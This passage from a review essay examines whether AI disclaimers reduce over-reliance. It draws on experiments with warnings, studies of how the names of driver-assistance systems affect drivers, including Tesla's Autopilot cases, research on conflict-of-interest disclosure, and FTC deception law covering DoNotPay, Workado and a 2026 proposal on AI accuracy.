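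In the third experiment, in August 2024, 512 German-speaking participants read an article by GPT-4 about social media and mental health. A group that read no introduction gave much the same ratings as a group that read only a basic description of AI. People who had read about the AI's limitations rated the article's author as more credible, the opposite of the second experiment. Henestrosa suggests that people may take any extra information about an unfamiliar technology as a sign of trustworthiness, even if it describes the technology's faults. In an older experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, people who learned why an automated aid might make mistakes also trusted and relied on it more, even when they shouldn't have.

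In the third experiment, 154 of the 665 people who had passed the earlier checks couldn't pick out the disclaimer's message when asked straight afterwards, and Henestrosa left them out of the analysis. The remaining participants remembered the warning, but it still didn't make the article seem less credible to them. So getting people to notice a disclaimer may not be enough, although these experiments measured credibility and gave participants no advice to follow.

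Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, found no significant effect of where a disclaimer appeared, but had only self-reports from 52 people.

### Lessons as an alternative to warnings

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave some Estonian high school seniors a short lesson rather than a one-sentence warning. The lesson was a text about how ChatGPT works, what its limits are and how to use it properly. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Overall, they adopted 52.1% of the wrong recommendations, and the lesson did not significantly reduce this. According to a University of Warwick summary of the study, the lesson may also have led students to reject more of the right recommendations.

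Ibrahim and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that a false sense of understanding makes people rely more on AI. That seems to be a misreading, because the lesson led students to reject good advice, and so to rely on AI less.

Urging people to be sceptical can also backfire. Peters and Scharlau ran two experiments in which people classified images with AI advice that got worse over time. The German research centre TRR 318 reports that calls for scepticism didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

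Other kinds of teaching look more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that AI literacy teaching improved how students regulated their use of a language model in a science task. Ayre, Taba and colleagues ran a trial with 592 Australian adults (*Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*), using a short animation or a set of images to teach people which health questions are risky to ask a chatbot. Both made people less inclined to ask the riskier questions and did not change their willingness to ask the safer ones. A disclaimer ought to produce the same selective caution, but the trial measured what people intended to ask, not whether they would follow a wrong answer.

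### What could explain the split?

The experiments differ in several ways that might explain their results. The table compares the experiments that tested a warning and recorded whether people accepted the advice or the chatbot's view of their conduct.

| Experiment | Position of the warning | Could people check the advice? | Did they accept less bad advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Banner above the chat | No, personal judgement | Not reliably |
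| Bo and colleagues, classroom | Inside the answers | Yes, with effort | Perhaps (p = 0.06) |
| Bo and colleagues, LSAT | Inside the answers | Yes, with effort | Yes, by 12 points |
| Bo and colleagues, jars | Inside the answers | Only roughly | Slightly, but less good advice too |
| Vicente and Matute, first | Before the task | Yes, easily | Yes, in part of the task |
| Vicente and Matute, second | Before the task | Yes, easily | Yes, by about 12 points |
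| Vicente and Matute, third | Before the task | Yes, easily | Not reliably |

Where a warning appears does not explain much about how well it works. The classroom and LSAT results fit the idea that a warning should work better inside an answer, because people read it just as they are deciding what to do. But the warning in Vicente and Matute's second experiment appeared on a separate screen before the task and worked at least as well, while the disclaimer inside the advice about the jars did little good. None of these experiments put the same warning in both places, so none tests the effect of position directly.

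It is less clear whether specific warnings work better than general ones. When the system was on, Vicente and Matute's "20% wrong" message reduced mistakes by 16 percentage points in the first experiment, compared with giving no figure. Their general reminder reduced mistakes by about 12 points in the second experiment and 3 in the third. But the first experiment tested students and the other two tested people recruited online, and nobody compared the two messages directly. The banners about flattery had no reliable effect on how people viewed their own conduct, although they were quite specific about what the chatbot might do wrong. None of these warnings identified which answers were most likely to be wrong.

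Differences in how well people can check the advice fit the results better. A warning gives people a reason to look again, which helps only if they can find the mistake. People can notice a flaw in an LSAT argument by rereading the question, but they can't count the beans hidden in the middle of a jar by looking at a photograph. With the jar, all they can do is trust the advice a little less. Checking is even harder for someone who has just told a chatbot her side of a quarrel, because the other person isn't there to correct the story.

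Even when users can check the advice, though, a warning may have little effect. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, which had the easiest task, the warning barely reduced mistakes while the system was on. Warnings can also have some effect on tasks with no right answer. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) found that people relied less on AI help with their writing after learning that the AI might have its own values. Perhaps this worked because people care whether a text expresses their own views and can tell when it doesn't.

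The studies may also disagree partly because their samples were small. The reduction in mistakes was about 0.27 standard deviations in the classroom and roughly 0.37 and 0.08 in Vicente and Matute's second and third experiments. If the true effect were between 0.1 and 0.2 everywhere, results could easily vary this much, and the small studies that found clear effects would have done so partly by chance. That range is also compatible with the flattery experiment. The outcomes are too different to combine properly, but a small effect would explain why the same warning worked in one experiment and apparently failed in the next.

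### Changes in opinion and changes in behaviour

The flattery experiment suggests that a warning can change people's opinion of a chatbot without much reducing its influence. In two other studies, warnings seem to have affected what people did more than their opinion of the system. In the classroom, the reminders made no significant difference to how much students trusted the tutor or how helpful they found it, but may have protected their marks. In Vicente and Matute's second experiment, people who had seen the warning followed far fewer wrong recommendations. But those who noticed errors estimated the system's error rate at 24% on average, compared with 21% among people who hadn't seen the warning, a difference that chance could explain.

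A company that judges its disclaimer by how much trust customers report might therefore drop a warning that makes them check more carefully, or keep one that doesn't change their behavior.

In all three of Vicente and Matute's experiments, participants who followed more of the system's bad advice also expressed more trust in medical AI. The researchers asked about trust at the end, so people may have followed the system because they trusted it, or decided they trusted it because they had been following it.

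Knowing that a system makes mistakes does not stop people from accepting them. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who used the system noticed that it made errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still followed about a third of its wrong recommendations, even though people working alone almost always got those samples right.

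## When a bold claim and a warning conflict, which one do users follow?

When a product comes with both a claim that it is competent and a warning, people tend to remember the warning but act more on the claim. They can repeat the instruction to stay alert and still believe the product can do things it can't. The best evidence comes from cars, because researchers have recorded what drivers did with their hands on a real highway. The few tests on chatbots mostly measured trust.

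### Chatbots that sound sure

The closest test on a chatbot is *Empowering Calibrated (Dis-)Trust in Conversational Agents* by Metzger, Miller and colleagues (2024). In an online study with 594 people, they varied whether participants first read a warning that a mock-up chatbot could give wrong information, and whether the chatbot wrote in an authoritative style. The warning did not affect trust, but the authoritative style raised it. People who trusted the chatbot more also had more favourable attitudes afterwards towards the subject they had discussed.

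An authoritative style is a weak credential claim because it suggests competence without naming a qualification. It may still affect people more than a title does. In the financial-advice experiment by Kapadia and colleagues, writing like a certified planner improved people's ratings more than a correct label did. But Metzger and colleagues did not measure reliance.

A later experiment supports half of their result. Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues asked 508 people to evaluate a chatbot that gave information about nanoparticles in sunscreen. A disclaimer about its uncertain training data had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found the information. People's prior attitudes mattered more. The experiment didn't pair the disclaimer with a competing claim, so it doesn't test the effect of style.

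Todkar tested the two together by adding phrases such as "experts recommend" and "millions of people" to half of a set of short texts, which appeared with or without a disclaimer. The phrases did not raise trust, which averaged 3.90 out of 5 with them and 3.97 without. They also did not change how strongly people said the disclaimer had influenced them. The second result means little, because people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12, almost as high as the 3.23 to 3.40 from people who saw one. One participant said the disclaimer raised their confidence because it made the AI seem aware of its limits.

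A warning may also help a chatbot keep its users after it makes a mistake. Weiler (2021), in *Immunizing with information*, reports an experiment with 558 users of a chatbot that failed to respond properly. Users were less likely to leave after the failure if they had read beforehand that the chatbot performed poorly. People sometimes turn against an "expert" machine once they see it fail, so a company that advertises an expert and adds "can make mistakes" might increase reliance at first and lose less of it later. That is a guess, since Weiler's experiment tested only messages about performance.

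### What drivers infer from a name

Carmakers have combined bold claims with warnings in the same way for about a decade. Partial automation can steer a car and control its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla named its system "Autopilot", but its manual described the steering function as a "hands-on feature".

In 2018, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit that insurers fund, surveyed 2,005 drivers by phone for *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020). Interviewers gave the names of five driver-assistance systems, but not their makers, and asked which behaviours would be safe while each system was on. Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests* reports that about 48% of drivers thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with 33%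 for "ProPilot Assist" and 21% for "Traffic Jam Assist". The slides in IIHS's *Driving automation research program* (2022) show smaller gaps for milder behaviour. Depending on the name, 60% to 68% of drivers thought it safe to talk with a passenger.

Names can also lead people to underestimate a system. Fewer than 30% of drivers thought it safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Super Cruise", although Cadillac designed it for hands-free driving.

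A second survey, AAA's *What's In A Name?* (2018), is less informative. It found that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves. All three names contain the word "pilot", so without a plainer name for comparison, we can't tell how much of the 40% comes from the wording and how much from a general belief that new cars drive themselves.

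When German regulators objected to the name Autopilot in 2016, Tesla commissioned an online survey of 675 German owners, which puls Marktforschung published as *Awareness and utilization of the Autopilot* (2016). Tesla said that 98% of those owners understood what the system could and couldn't do (Korosec, 2016, *Tesla to Germany*).

The surveys are compatible. The American drivers heard only a name, so their answers show the effect of the claim without the warning. The German owners had bought the car and could have learned its rules from the manual, the screen or the salesperson. Owners could also know that they had to pay attention and still be wrong about what the car would do in an emergency, as an experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety later found.

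### One car with two names

In *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, Singer and Jenness (2020) gave drivers a claim and a warning together. They recruited 90 people near Washington, DC, who had never used partial automation, and trained them to use a Cadillac with Super Cruise, with the brand covered up. Half were told the system was called "DriveAssist" and were given materials that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. The other half were told it was called "AutonoDrive" and were given materials that stressed what it could do and how much work it would save them.

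Both versions contained the same important safety information and nothing false, but they differed in tone. The DriveAssist brochure showed a driver with her hands in her lap near the wheel, while the AutonoDrive brochure showed her smiling with her hands behind her head. The narrator of the AutonoDrive video sounded energetic until he came to the limitations, which he read quickly and flatly, like the legal text at the end of a radio advertisement.

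After training, 88 of the 90 participants understood the warning, correctly saying that they could take their hands off the wheel but had to pay attention and be ready to steer or brake at all times. Yet the AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident that the car would avoid a crash by itself in all eight situations the researchers described, such as a deer walking towards the lane. It was also more willing to eat or hold a phone conversation while using the system.

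Everyone then drove about 31 miles on a highway with a researcher in the passenger seat. Cameras recorded the drivers' hands and feet during four two-minute stretches.

| | "DriveAssist" | "AutonoDrive" |
|---|---|---|
| Time with hands away from the wheel, first stretch | 61% | 81% |
| Time with hands away from the wheel, all stretches | 77% | 88% |
| Time with feet away from the pedals, all stretches | 54% | 70% |
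| Knew after the drive that the system can't respond to vehicles beside it | 84% | 44% |
| Thought after the drive that the name oversold the system | 11% | 42% |

The system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, so the first three rows show confidence rather than misuse. The fourth row is more worrying because more than half of the AutonoDrive group still had a false belief about the car after driving it, and a driver with that belief might not react when a truck drifts into her lane.

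The test most relevant to safety was inconclusive. Near the end of the outward journey, the car handed back control without advance notice, sounding an alert and flashing a red light on the steering wheel. In the AutonoDrive group, 23% of drivers took more than five seconds to grip the wheel, compared with 6% in the DriveAssist group. But Singer and Jenness had chosen four seconds as the limit for a safe response, and the difference between the groups at that limit was not significant (p = 0.22). Only 76 drivers provided usable response times.

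After about 35 minutes of uneventful driving, the two groups differed significantly in only three of the eight crash situations. The gap narrowed because the DriveAssist drivers, who had received the more careful training, became more confident in five of the eight. The drive had led them to overestimate what the car could do. The AutonoDrive drivers did not become more cautious.

The experiment is a fair test of a marketing campaign, but it can't isolate the effect of the name, because the pictures, the tone of voice and the demonstrator's enthusiasm changed with it. It does show that people can get an inaccurate idea of a product even when they are given every important warning, because the material around the warnings also affects what they believe.

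Singer and Jenness describe two earlier studies that help explain how the effects of claims and warnings change over time. In a 2013 simulator experiment by Beggiato and Krems, 51 people read one of three descriptions of a cruise control that adjusts to traffic. Those who read an overstated description trusted the system less after each drive and finished with the lowest trust of any group. In a 2015 study on real roads, 15 drivers used such a system ten times over two months. They tended to forget limitations they had learned about in training but never met on the road. So users may stop believing an inflated claim if the product fails often, but they tend to forget a warning about a failure they rarely see.

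Driving simulators also let researchers test emergencies. Körber and colleagues (2018) gave people introductions that either promoted or lowered trust in a more advanced system that lets drivers stop watching the road. Those who read the trust-promoting version looked away for longer, reacted more slowly when they had to take over and were more likely to crash.

### California's case against Tesla

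California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car manufacturers and dealers, accused Tesla of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". It also objected to a line on Tesla's website about trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla cited its warnings in its defense, and its lawyer argued at a hearing in July 2025 that it had "clearly and consistently" explained that the cars need supervision (Insurance Journal, *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold*, 2025).

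The administrative judge rejected this. According to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*, she found that "Autopilot" followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers, and that "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". She proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The department adopted her findings on 16 December 2025 but reduced the penalty, according to *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for a month.

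On 17 February, the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had complied by no longer using "Autopilot" to market its cars in California, and would keep its licences. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", which includes the warning in the claim itself. It is unclear whether drivers understand the longer name any better.

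A few days earlier, Tesla had sued to overturn the finding, arguing that the department never proved that consumers were confused. The suit still appears to be pending. Electrek, which is scathing about the suit, says a poll by Tesla's own expert found that the systems' names left roughly a third of buyers at least partly confused about what the systems could do. If that is right, most buyers were not confused, but a third is still a large share to misunderstand whether a car needs a driver.

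Juries have split over Tesla's warnings to drivers. Jurors in a California crash case thought Tesla had clearly told drivers that Autopilot was not driverless, and awarded the plaintiff nothing (CarExpert, *California jury finds against plaintiff in Tesla Autopilot case*). In a 2025 Miami trial over a fatal crash, the engineering professor Missy Cummings testified that the manual was hard for drivers to access and that drivers had been ignoring the car's on-screen warnings (Insurance Journal, *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Testifies*, 2025). The jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla, which a judge upheld in February 2026.

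Tesla has begun calling Full Self-Driving "Assisted Driving" in several European countries while it seeks approval. Regulators there had objected to the old name because the driver remains fully responsible, as The News International reported in *Tesla renames 'full self-driving' to 'assisted driving' in Europe* (2026).

Claims, like warnings, affect only the people who see them. In October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order letting thousands of California buyers sue Tesla together over its statement that its cars had all the hardware needed for full self-driving. The judges said the buyers could not show that everyone in the group had been exposed to the statement, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). They did not decide whether the statement was false, and the buyers have asked the full court to reconsider.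 A product's name is harder to miss than a sentence on a website, which is one reason it can outweigh a warning in the manual.

### Disclaimers on supplements and testimonials

Since 1994, US companies have been allowed to say that a dietary supplement "supports memory" without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but they must add that the FDA has not evaluated the statement and that the product is not intended to treat any disease. Kesselheim, Connolly and colleagues (2015) reviewed research on this notice and concluded, in the words of their title, that "Mandatory Disclaimers on Dietary Supplements Do Not Reliably Communicate the Intended Issues."

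The wording may be part of the problem. Shoppers can understand "supports memory" immediately, but the notice describes what a regulator has not done, so they have to work out what that means for the pill. They might also reasonably assume that the government would not allow stores to sell a useless or dangerous product.

Advertisers use a similar pairing when they print a customer's account of a spectacular result above the words "results not typical". In copy tests for the Federal Trade Commission in the early 2000s, Manoj Hastak and Michael Mazis showed people such advertisements and asked what they had understood from them. They also tried a stronger disclaimer, which warned that the testimonials came from only a few people and that buyers were unlikely to do as well. Both disclaimers were clear and prominent, but neither did enough to stop people from concluding that the results were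 typical.

That finding suggests that making disclaimers larger won't fix them, since the ones Hastak and Mazis tested were already prominent and clearly worded. A general denial was still weaker than a specific success story. "Not typical" does not give readers a figure to replace the customer's forty pounds of weight loss, so they may keep the forty pounds in mind and only feel a little less sure of it. "Can make mistakes" has the same weakness beside "98% accurate".

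### When disclosure makes advice worse

A disclosure can do harm as well as fail to help. The best-known demonstration is *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), in which Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to guess the value of jars of coins. The guessers saw each jar briefly and from a distance, while advisers could examine it closely before suggesting a value. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others when it was too high.

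Advisers with an incentive to be accurate suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested about $20 when the guesser didn't know about that incentive and about $24 when the guesser did. Guessers who knew discounted the advice more, but not by enough to cancel the extra $4, so they guessed higher and earned less than guessers who didn't know.

The advisers exaggerated more, perhaps because they expected the guessers to discount their advice or because they felt that a fair warning entitled them to exaggerate. The guessers also couldn't disregard the suggested number, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Someone who hears "$24" and decides to be sceptical will usually adjust down from $24, but not far enough.

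A disclosure can make people feel pressured to follow advice they distrust. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people trusted an adviser less after learning of a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to comply, because refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure eased when the disclosure came from someone other than the adviser, or when people could decide in private.

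Later work also found benefits from disclosure. The advisers in the coin experiment could not change their incentives, but in *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Those who would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down. Craswell had this effect in mind when he argued that disclosure can push sellers to improve. Sah (2019) also found that disclosure can make advisers less biased when it reminds them of a professional duty to put clients first. The harm found in the original experiment therefore depends on whether the adviser can do anything to make the disclosure less embarrassing.

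### From cars and coin jars to chatbots

Chatbot users seem likely to make the guessers' mistake too, and in one respect they have a harder task. The guessers knew their advisers wanted high guesses, so they knew which way to adjust, but they still adjusted too little. A user who reads that a chatbot "can make mistakes" can't tell from the warning whether a suggested dose is too high, too low or exactly right, so she can't correct the number and can only check it or ignore the warning.

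The advisers' behaviour is less relevant to chatbots, because a disclaimer under the text box doesn't make a chatbot exaggerate. But the company's managers could behave like Cain's advisers if they felt that a disclaimer entitled them to advertise more boldly or release a less reliable product. Users may also feel less pressure to follow a chatbot's advice, because most people can ignore a chatbot without worrying about its feelings.

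Most of the differences between driving and taking advice favour the driver. Super Cruise uses a camera to check whether the driver is looking ahead, sends increasingly urgent alerts if she isn't, and eventually stops the car. The warnings therefore arrive when she needs them. A chatbot can't detect whether a user has checked an answer, and the user may act on it days later, after closing the chat. The user probably asked because he couldn't judge the matter himself, whereas a licensed driver can see that the car is leaving its lane.

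Uneventful experience should have a similar effect on chatbot users. A user who gets fifty good answers is in much the same position as the DriveAssist drivers after their highway trip. She has learned how the chatbot handles ordinary questions, but nothing about the rare one it gets badly wrong. As chatbots improve, users will see fewer failures, which will make warnings about them easier to forget.

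Each fluent, well-organised answer from a chatbot also reinforces the claim that it is competent, an advantage that a name like "AutonoDrive" in a car brochure doesn't have. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that people deferred to an AI assistant over experts even when it wasn't specially designed to encourage this, and that a neutral version was at least as persuasive as versions tailored to the user or made to sound warm. A company could therefore remove "expert" from its website, as Tesla removed "Autopilot" in California, and its chatbot's answers could still give users much of the same impression of expertise.

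## When does US law treat a credential claim as deceptive?

Under US federal law, a credential claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company can also break the law by making an objective claim without evidence, even if the claim later proves true. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", does not have to prove that anyone relied on the claim.

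The clearest AI case is against DoNotPay, which advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The company claimed the service was an adequate substitute for a human lawyer, and in September 2024 the FTC charged that it was not. According to the FTC (2025), the complaint alleged that DoNotPay had not tested whether its "AI lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer when it drafted documents and gave advice, and had not hired or retained any attorneys to check the quality and accuracy of its legal features. DoNotPay settled, so no judge ruled on whether the slogan was deceptive.

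### The three-part test

The FTC (1983) explained how it identifies deception in a policy statement, written as a letter to a congressional committee, and it still uses the same test. It finds deception if:

- a company says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead;
- the people likely to be misled are consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances; and
- the point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect which product they choose or what they do with it.

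An express claim, such as "98% accurate," states its meaning directly. For an implied claim, the FTC looks at the whole advertisement, and if that doesn't settle the meaning, it requires outside evidence such as a consumer survey. The label on Listerine mouthwash put "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" directly before a mention of colds and sore throats, and the FTC concluded that the maker had implied Listerine could prevent or cure colds. Similarly, people could easily take "robot lawyer" to mean that the product's work is as good as a human lawyer's, even though the phrase doesn't literally promise that.

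The FTC is more cautious about finding deception when a company has said nothing. It dismissed a complaint against sellers of unmarked crafts in Alaska because nobody had shown that shoppers assumed Alaska Natives had made the crafts by hand.

If an advertisement has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one, and misleading a "significant minority" of reasonable consumers is enough. A company is not liable for every misunderstanding. Under one much-quoted decision, a baker may sell Danish pastry made in America, although a few people may think it comes from Denmark. California decided its Tesla case under its own law, but Tesla's product names left a third of buyers at least partly confused, which would probably be a large enough minority for the FTC too.

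When a company aims a claim at a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member would understand it. The agency judges an advertisement to doctors by what doctors know, and a supposed cure sold to dying people by how it would affect them. A caveat that only a lawyer would understand should therefore do little to protect a company that sells legal help to people who can't afford a lawyer.

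Companies may defend a grand title as puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. The FTC rejected this defence for a television antenna sold as an "electronic miracle", because the phrase made the seller's other exaggerated claims more believable. DoNotPay claimed that its "robot lawyer" could do a lawyer's work. Although the title sounds like a joke, anyone could test the claim by giving a lawyer the same task.

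The FTC is stricter about claims of expertise than about boasts. It generally treats an expert's opinion as a statement of fact, because people can ordinarily rely on experts, and it can act against an opinion that misrepresents the qualifications of the person who holds it. That reasoning seems to apply to chatbots that say they hold a licence. States have sued over such chatbots under their own laws.

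Most credential claims easily count as material. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, since a company is unlikely to pay to advertise something its customers don't care about. It also tends to presume this of claims about a product's purpose, safety or effectiveness. Another agency's findings about a product may be material too, so falsely claiming a regulator's approval could count as deceptive.

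A claim can also be material because it affects how people use a product after buying it. The FTC cites its complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter. A title that led a DoNotPay subscriber to file a document without having anyone check it would similarly affect how they used the product.

### Fine print and false headlines

The FTC judges an advertisement by its net impression, the overall message a reasonable consumer takes from it. An accurate sentence further down may not correct a false headline, because many people will read only the headline.

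One of the cases behind this rule involved a kind of credential, a survey of independent service technicians that Litton used to advertise its microwave ovens. Litton disclosed in fine print that the survey had covered only "Litton authorized" agencies, but the FTC held that this did not correct the headline's description of who had taken part. The FTC accepted another fine-print disclosure in the campaign ("Litton and one other brand") because that detail mattered much less. So a company can put a minor qualification in small type, but not one that changes the meaning of the claim.

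In another case, the FTC accepted that the body of an advertisement had corrected a possibly misleading headline about a contest, because people had to read the text to enter. An AI company might argue that its terms of use correct a misleading claim in the same way, since users have to accept them. But people can accept terms without reading them, as most of the NameDrop students did.

A vague disclaimer is not much better than a hidden one. Listerine's makers conceded that it would not absolutely prevent colds but promised fewer colds, and the FTC held that the concession did not correct the false message. Calling an AI product an "expert" and adding that it "can make mistakes" combines a claim and a disclaimer in much the same way. A late correction may also fail, because a company whose first contact with a customer is deceptive may have broken the law even if the customer learns the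 truth before she pays.

However, the FTC can't assume that no added wording could fix a misleading claim. In 1976, an appeals court rejected its view that nothing could make the slogan "Instant Tax Refund" acceptable. The FTC developed most of these rules from individual cases rather than experiments, but its later copy tests of the disclaimer "results not typical" gave them some experimental support.

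### Evidence before the claim

Substantiation is the evidence a company must have before it makes an objective claim about a product. The FTC reasons that such a claim implies the company has grounds for it, so a company without grounds misleads consumers about having them, even if the claim is true.

This rule makes cases against AI companies much easier to bring. The FTC could charge that DoNotPay had never compared its documents with a lawyer's. It did not have to show that the documents were worse, which might have meant having lawyers review hundreds of them.

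The evidence also has to support what consumers take the claim to mean. A pass on the bar exam is evidence that a system passed the exam, but not that it can replace a lawyer. The trial by Bean and colleagues suggests that testing the model alone isn't enough for a medical chatbot sold to the public, because people using the chatbot may do much worse than the model does by itself.

The FTC can act against an advertisement whose main message is true and well tested if reasonable consumers also take a false secondary message from it. The hypothetical legal chatbot was 98% accurate overall but much less accurate on appeal deadlines, so advertising the 98% figure would risk FTC action if tenants reasonably took it to cover those deadlines.

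In January 2025, the FTC voted 5–0 to approve a final order against DoNotPay. The order required the company to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. According to the FTC's case page, the notice had to warn them about the limitations of the legal features. The order also forbids the company to claim in its advertisements that the service can match a real lawyer's performance, unless it has adequate proof. The case page describes this ban more broadly, as covering claims to substitute for any professional service.

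### Why the FTC needn't prove reliance

The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead. It need not show that the claim deceived any particular consumer, according to the advocacy group Free Press (2026). The buyers who sued Tesla over its claim about self-driving hardware had a harder task, because to sue as a group they had to show that they had all been exposed to the claim.

This lets the FTC act before a claim has done much damage, and reliance on legal or medical advice is hard to observe anyway. But it also means the DoNotPay case doesn't show how much a title changes behaviour. The FTC's summaries don't give the number of subscribers who used a DoNotPay document when they would otherwise have hired a lawyer.

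Experiments on reliance could still matter in a contested case, because the FTC will consider evidence against its presumption that a claim is material. A company might cite Hanaki and colleagues' finding that fuller descriptions of an adviser did not increase reliance. This finding would not have helped DoNotPay much, because the experiment did not test an inflated title.

### Cases over accuracy

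Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had found an accuracy of only 53% on general-purpose text, about the same as a coin toss. According to the FTC, the underlying model could classify academic writing effectively, but Workado also marketed the tool for other kinds of text. The final order, issued in August 2025, bars Workado from making accuracy claims without evidence.

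IntelliVision claimed that its facial-recognition software had "zero gender or racial bias". The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this claim and had trained the software on images of about 100,000 people, not the millions it had advertised. A claim about the size of a training set is also a credential claim, because customers may take size as a sign of quality, although it doesn't measure accuracy.

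Other cases concerned Evolv's AI weapons screening and Air AI's claims about how much buyers could earn with its conversational AI. The digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF approve of all of these enforcement actions in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026), because each case was about what a company told consumers its product could do.

The FTC has since set aside one of its AI orders, against Rytr, but that case was about providing a writing tool that could generate fake customer reviews, not about a credential claim. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner, dissented. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, he argued that the agency was stretching its authority by penalising a developer because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the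 FTC withdrew the order, saying that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation.

That reversal does not mean the FTC has become more lenient toward false claims about AI. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) points out that Ferguson had voted for action against DoNotPay and was chairman when the FTC issued the Workado order.

### The July 2026 proposal

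On 1 July 2026, the FTC proposed a much broader use of its deception powers in a draft policy statement on the "Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems" (FTC, 2026). Its earlier AI cases were mostly about what products could do, while the draft concerns the objectives that developers build into them, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026). President Trump's executive order of December 2025 had directed the FTC to write the statement, and the commissioners voted 2–0 to seek public comment on it.

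The FTC argues that by marketing their AI systems as tools for solving problems, companies have represented "explicitly and implicitly" that the systems are meant to give the best output that technology and resources allow. Consumers therefore reasonably expect truthful and accurate answers. A company is likely to deceive them if it steers its system towards an objective they didn't ask for and wouldn't expect, unless it adequately discloses this.

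The FTC quotes marketing slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" and "Meet your thinking partner". These are mild credential claims, and under the proposal they would help create a promise about how the company designed the whole system. The FTC's example of a broken promise is a company that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices".

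The FTC also argues that complying with a state law does not excuse deceiving consumers. It singles out Colorado's revised AI law, which can make AI companies liable if their customers' use of a product leads to discrimination. The FTC says this liability might tempt developers to alter outputs, and that federal law overrides state law where the two conflict.

According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC does not object to hallucinations, the false statements that AI systems make because of technical limitations, but a company could still be liable for misrepresenting how often they happen. So the proposal would do little for someone whose chatbot hallucinates a drug dose, which is the main kind of danger that disclaimers such as "can make mistakes" address. It would matter more if the company had advertised too low an error rate.

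The FTC mostly applies its 1983 rules to disclosure. A company can avoid liability by telling users about its system's other objectives, but the notice cannot be "buried in terms of service" or obscured by later marketing. The further an objective differs from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure must be. The FTC does not explain how a company would keep users paying attention to a persistent disclosure, which is difficult because people quickly tune out repeated warnings.

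### Is there evidence for what users expect?

Many critics object that the FTC has not shown that consumers hold the expectation its argument depends on. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF point out that the draft cites no survey, study of consumer understanding or complaint data, although the FTC requires companies to substantiate their own claims. They also argue that the slogans the draft quotes make different promises. xAI advertises its chatbot Grok as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered", while Anthropic describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". Someone who compared these slogans would have reason to think the companies had different aims.

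Sayyed (2026) makes the most careful version of this objection in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*. He supports the FTC's treatment of disclaimers and its cases against false capability claims. But he argues that the FTC's own 1983 statement requires evidence of how consumers understand an implied claim unless its meaning is reasonably clear from the advertisement. He considers much of the quoted marketing puffery. He also notes that the FTC presumes the implied claim is material, although in 1983 it promised "special caution" about some claims of this kind.

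The FTC's main evidence about consumers is that they accept AI outputs without checking them more than 90% of the time. Sayyed replies that this may show that people rely on AI, but not what they expect a system to be trained to do. That seems right, since people may skip checking because they are busy. People who don't check might still expect a chatbot to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone, and the FTC concedes that pursuing several objectives at once will often match what consumers expect. The figure also comes from a *Forbes* article whose headline gives 91% as the share of users who don't fact-check AI, not the share of outputs that go unchecked.

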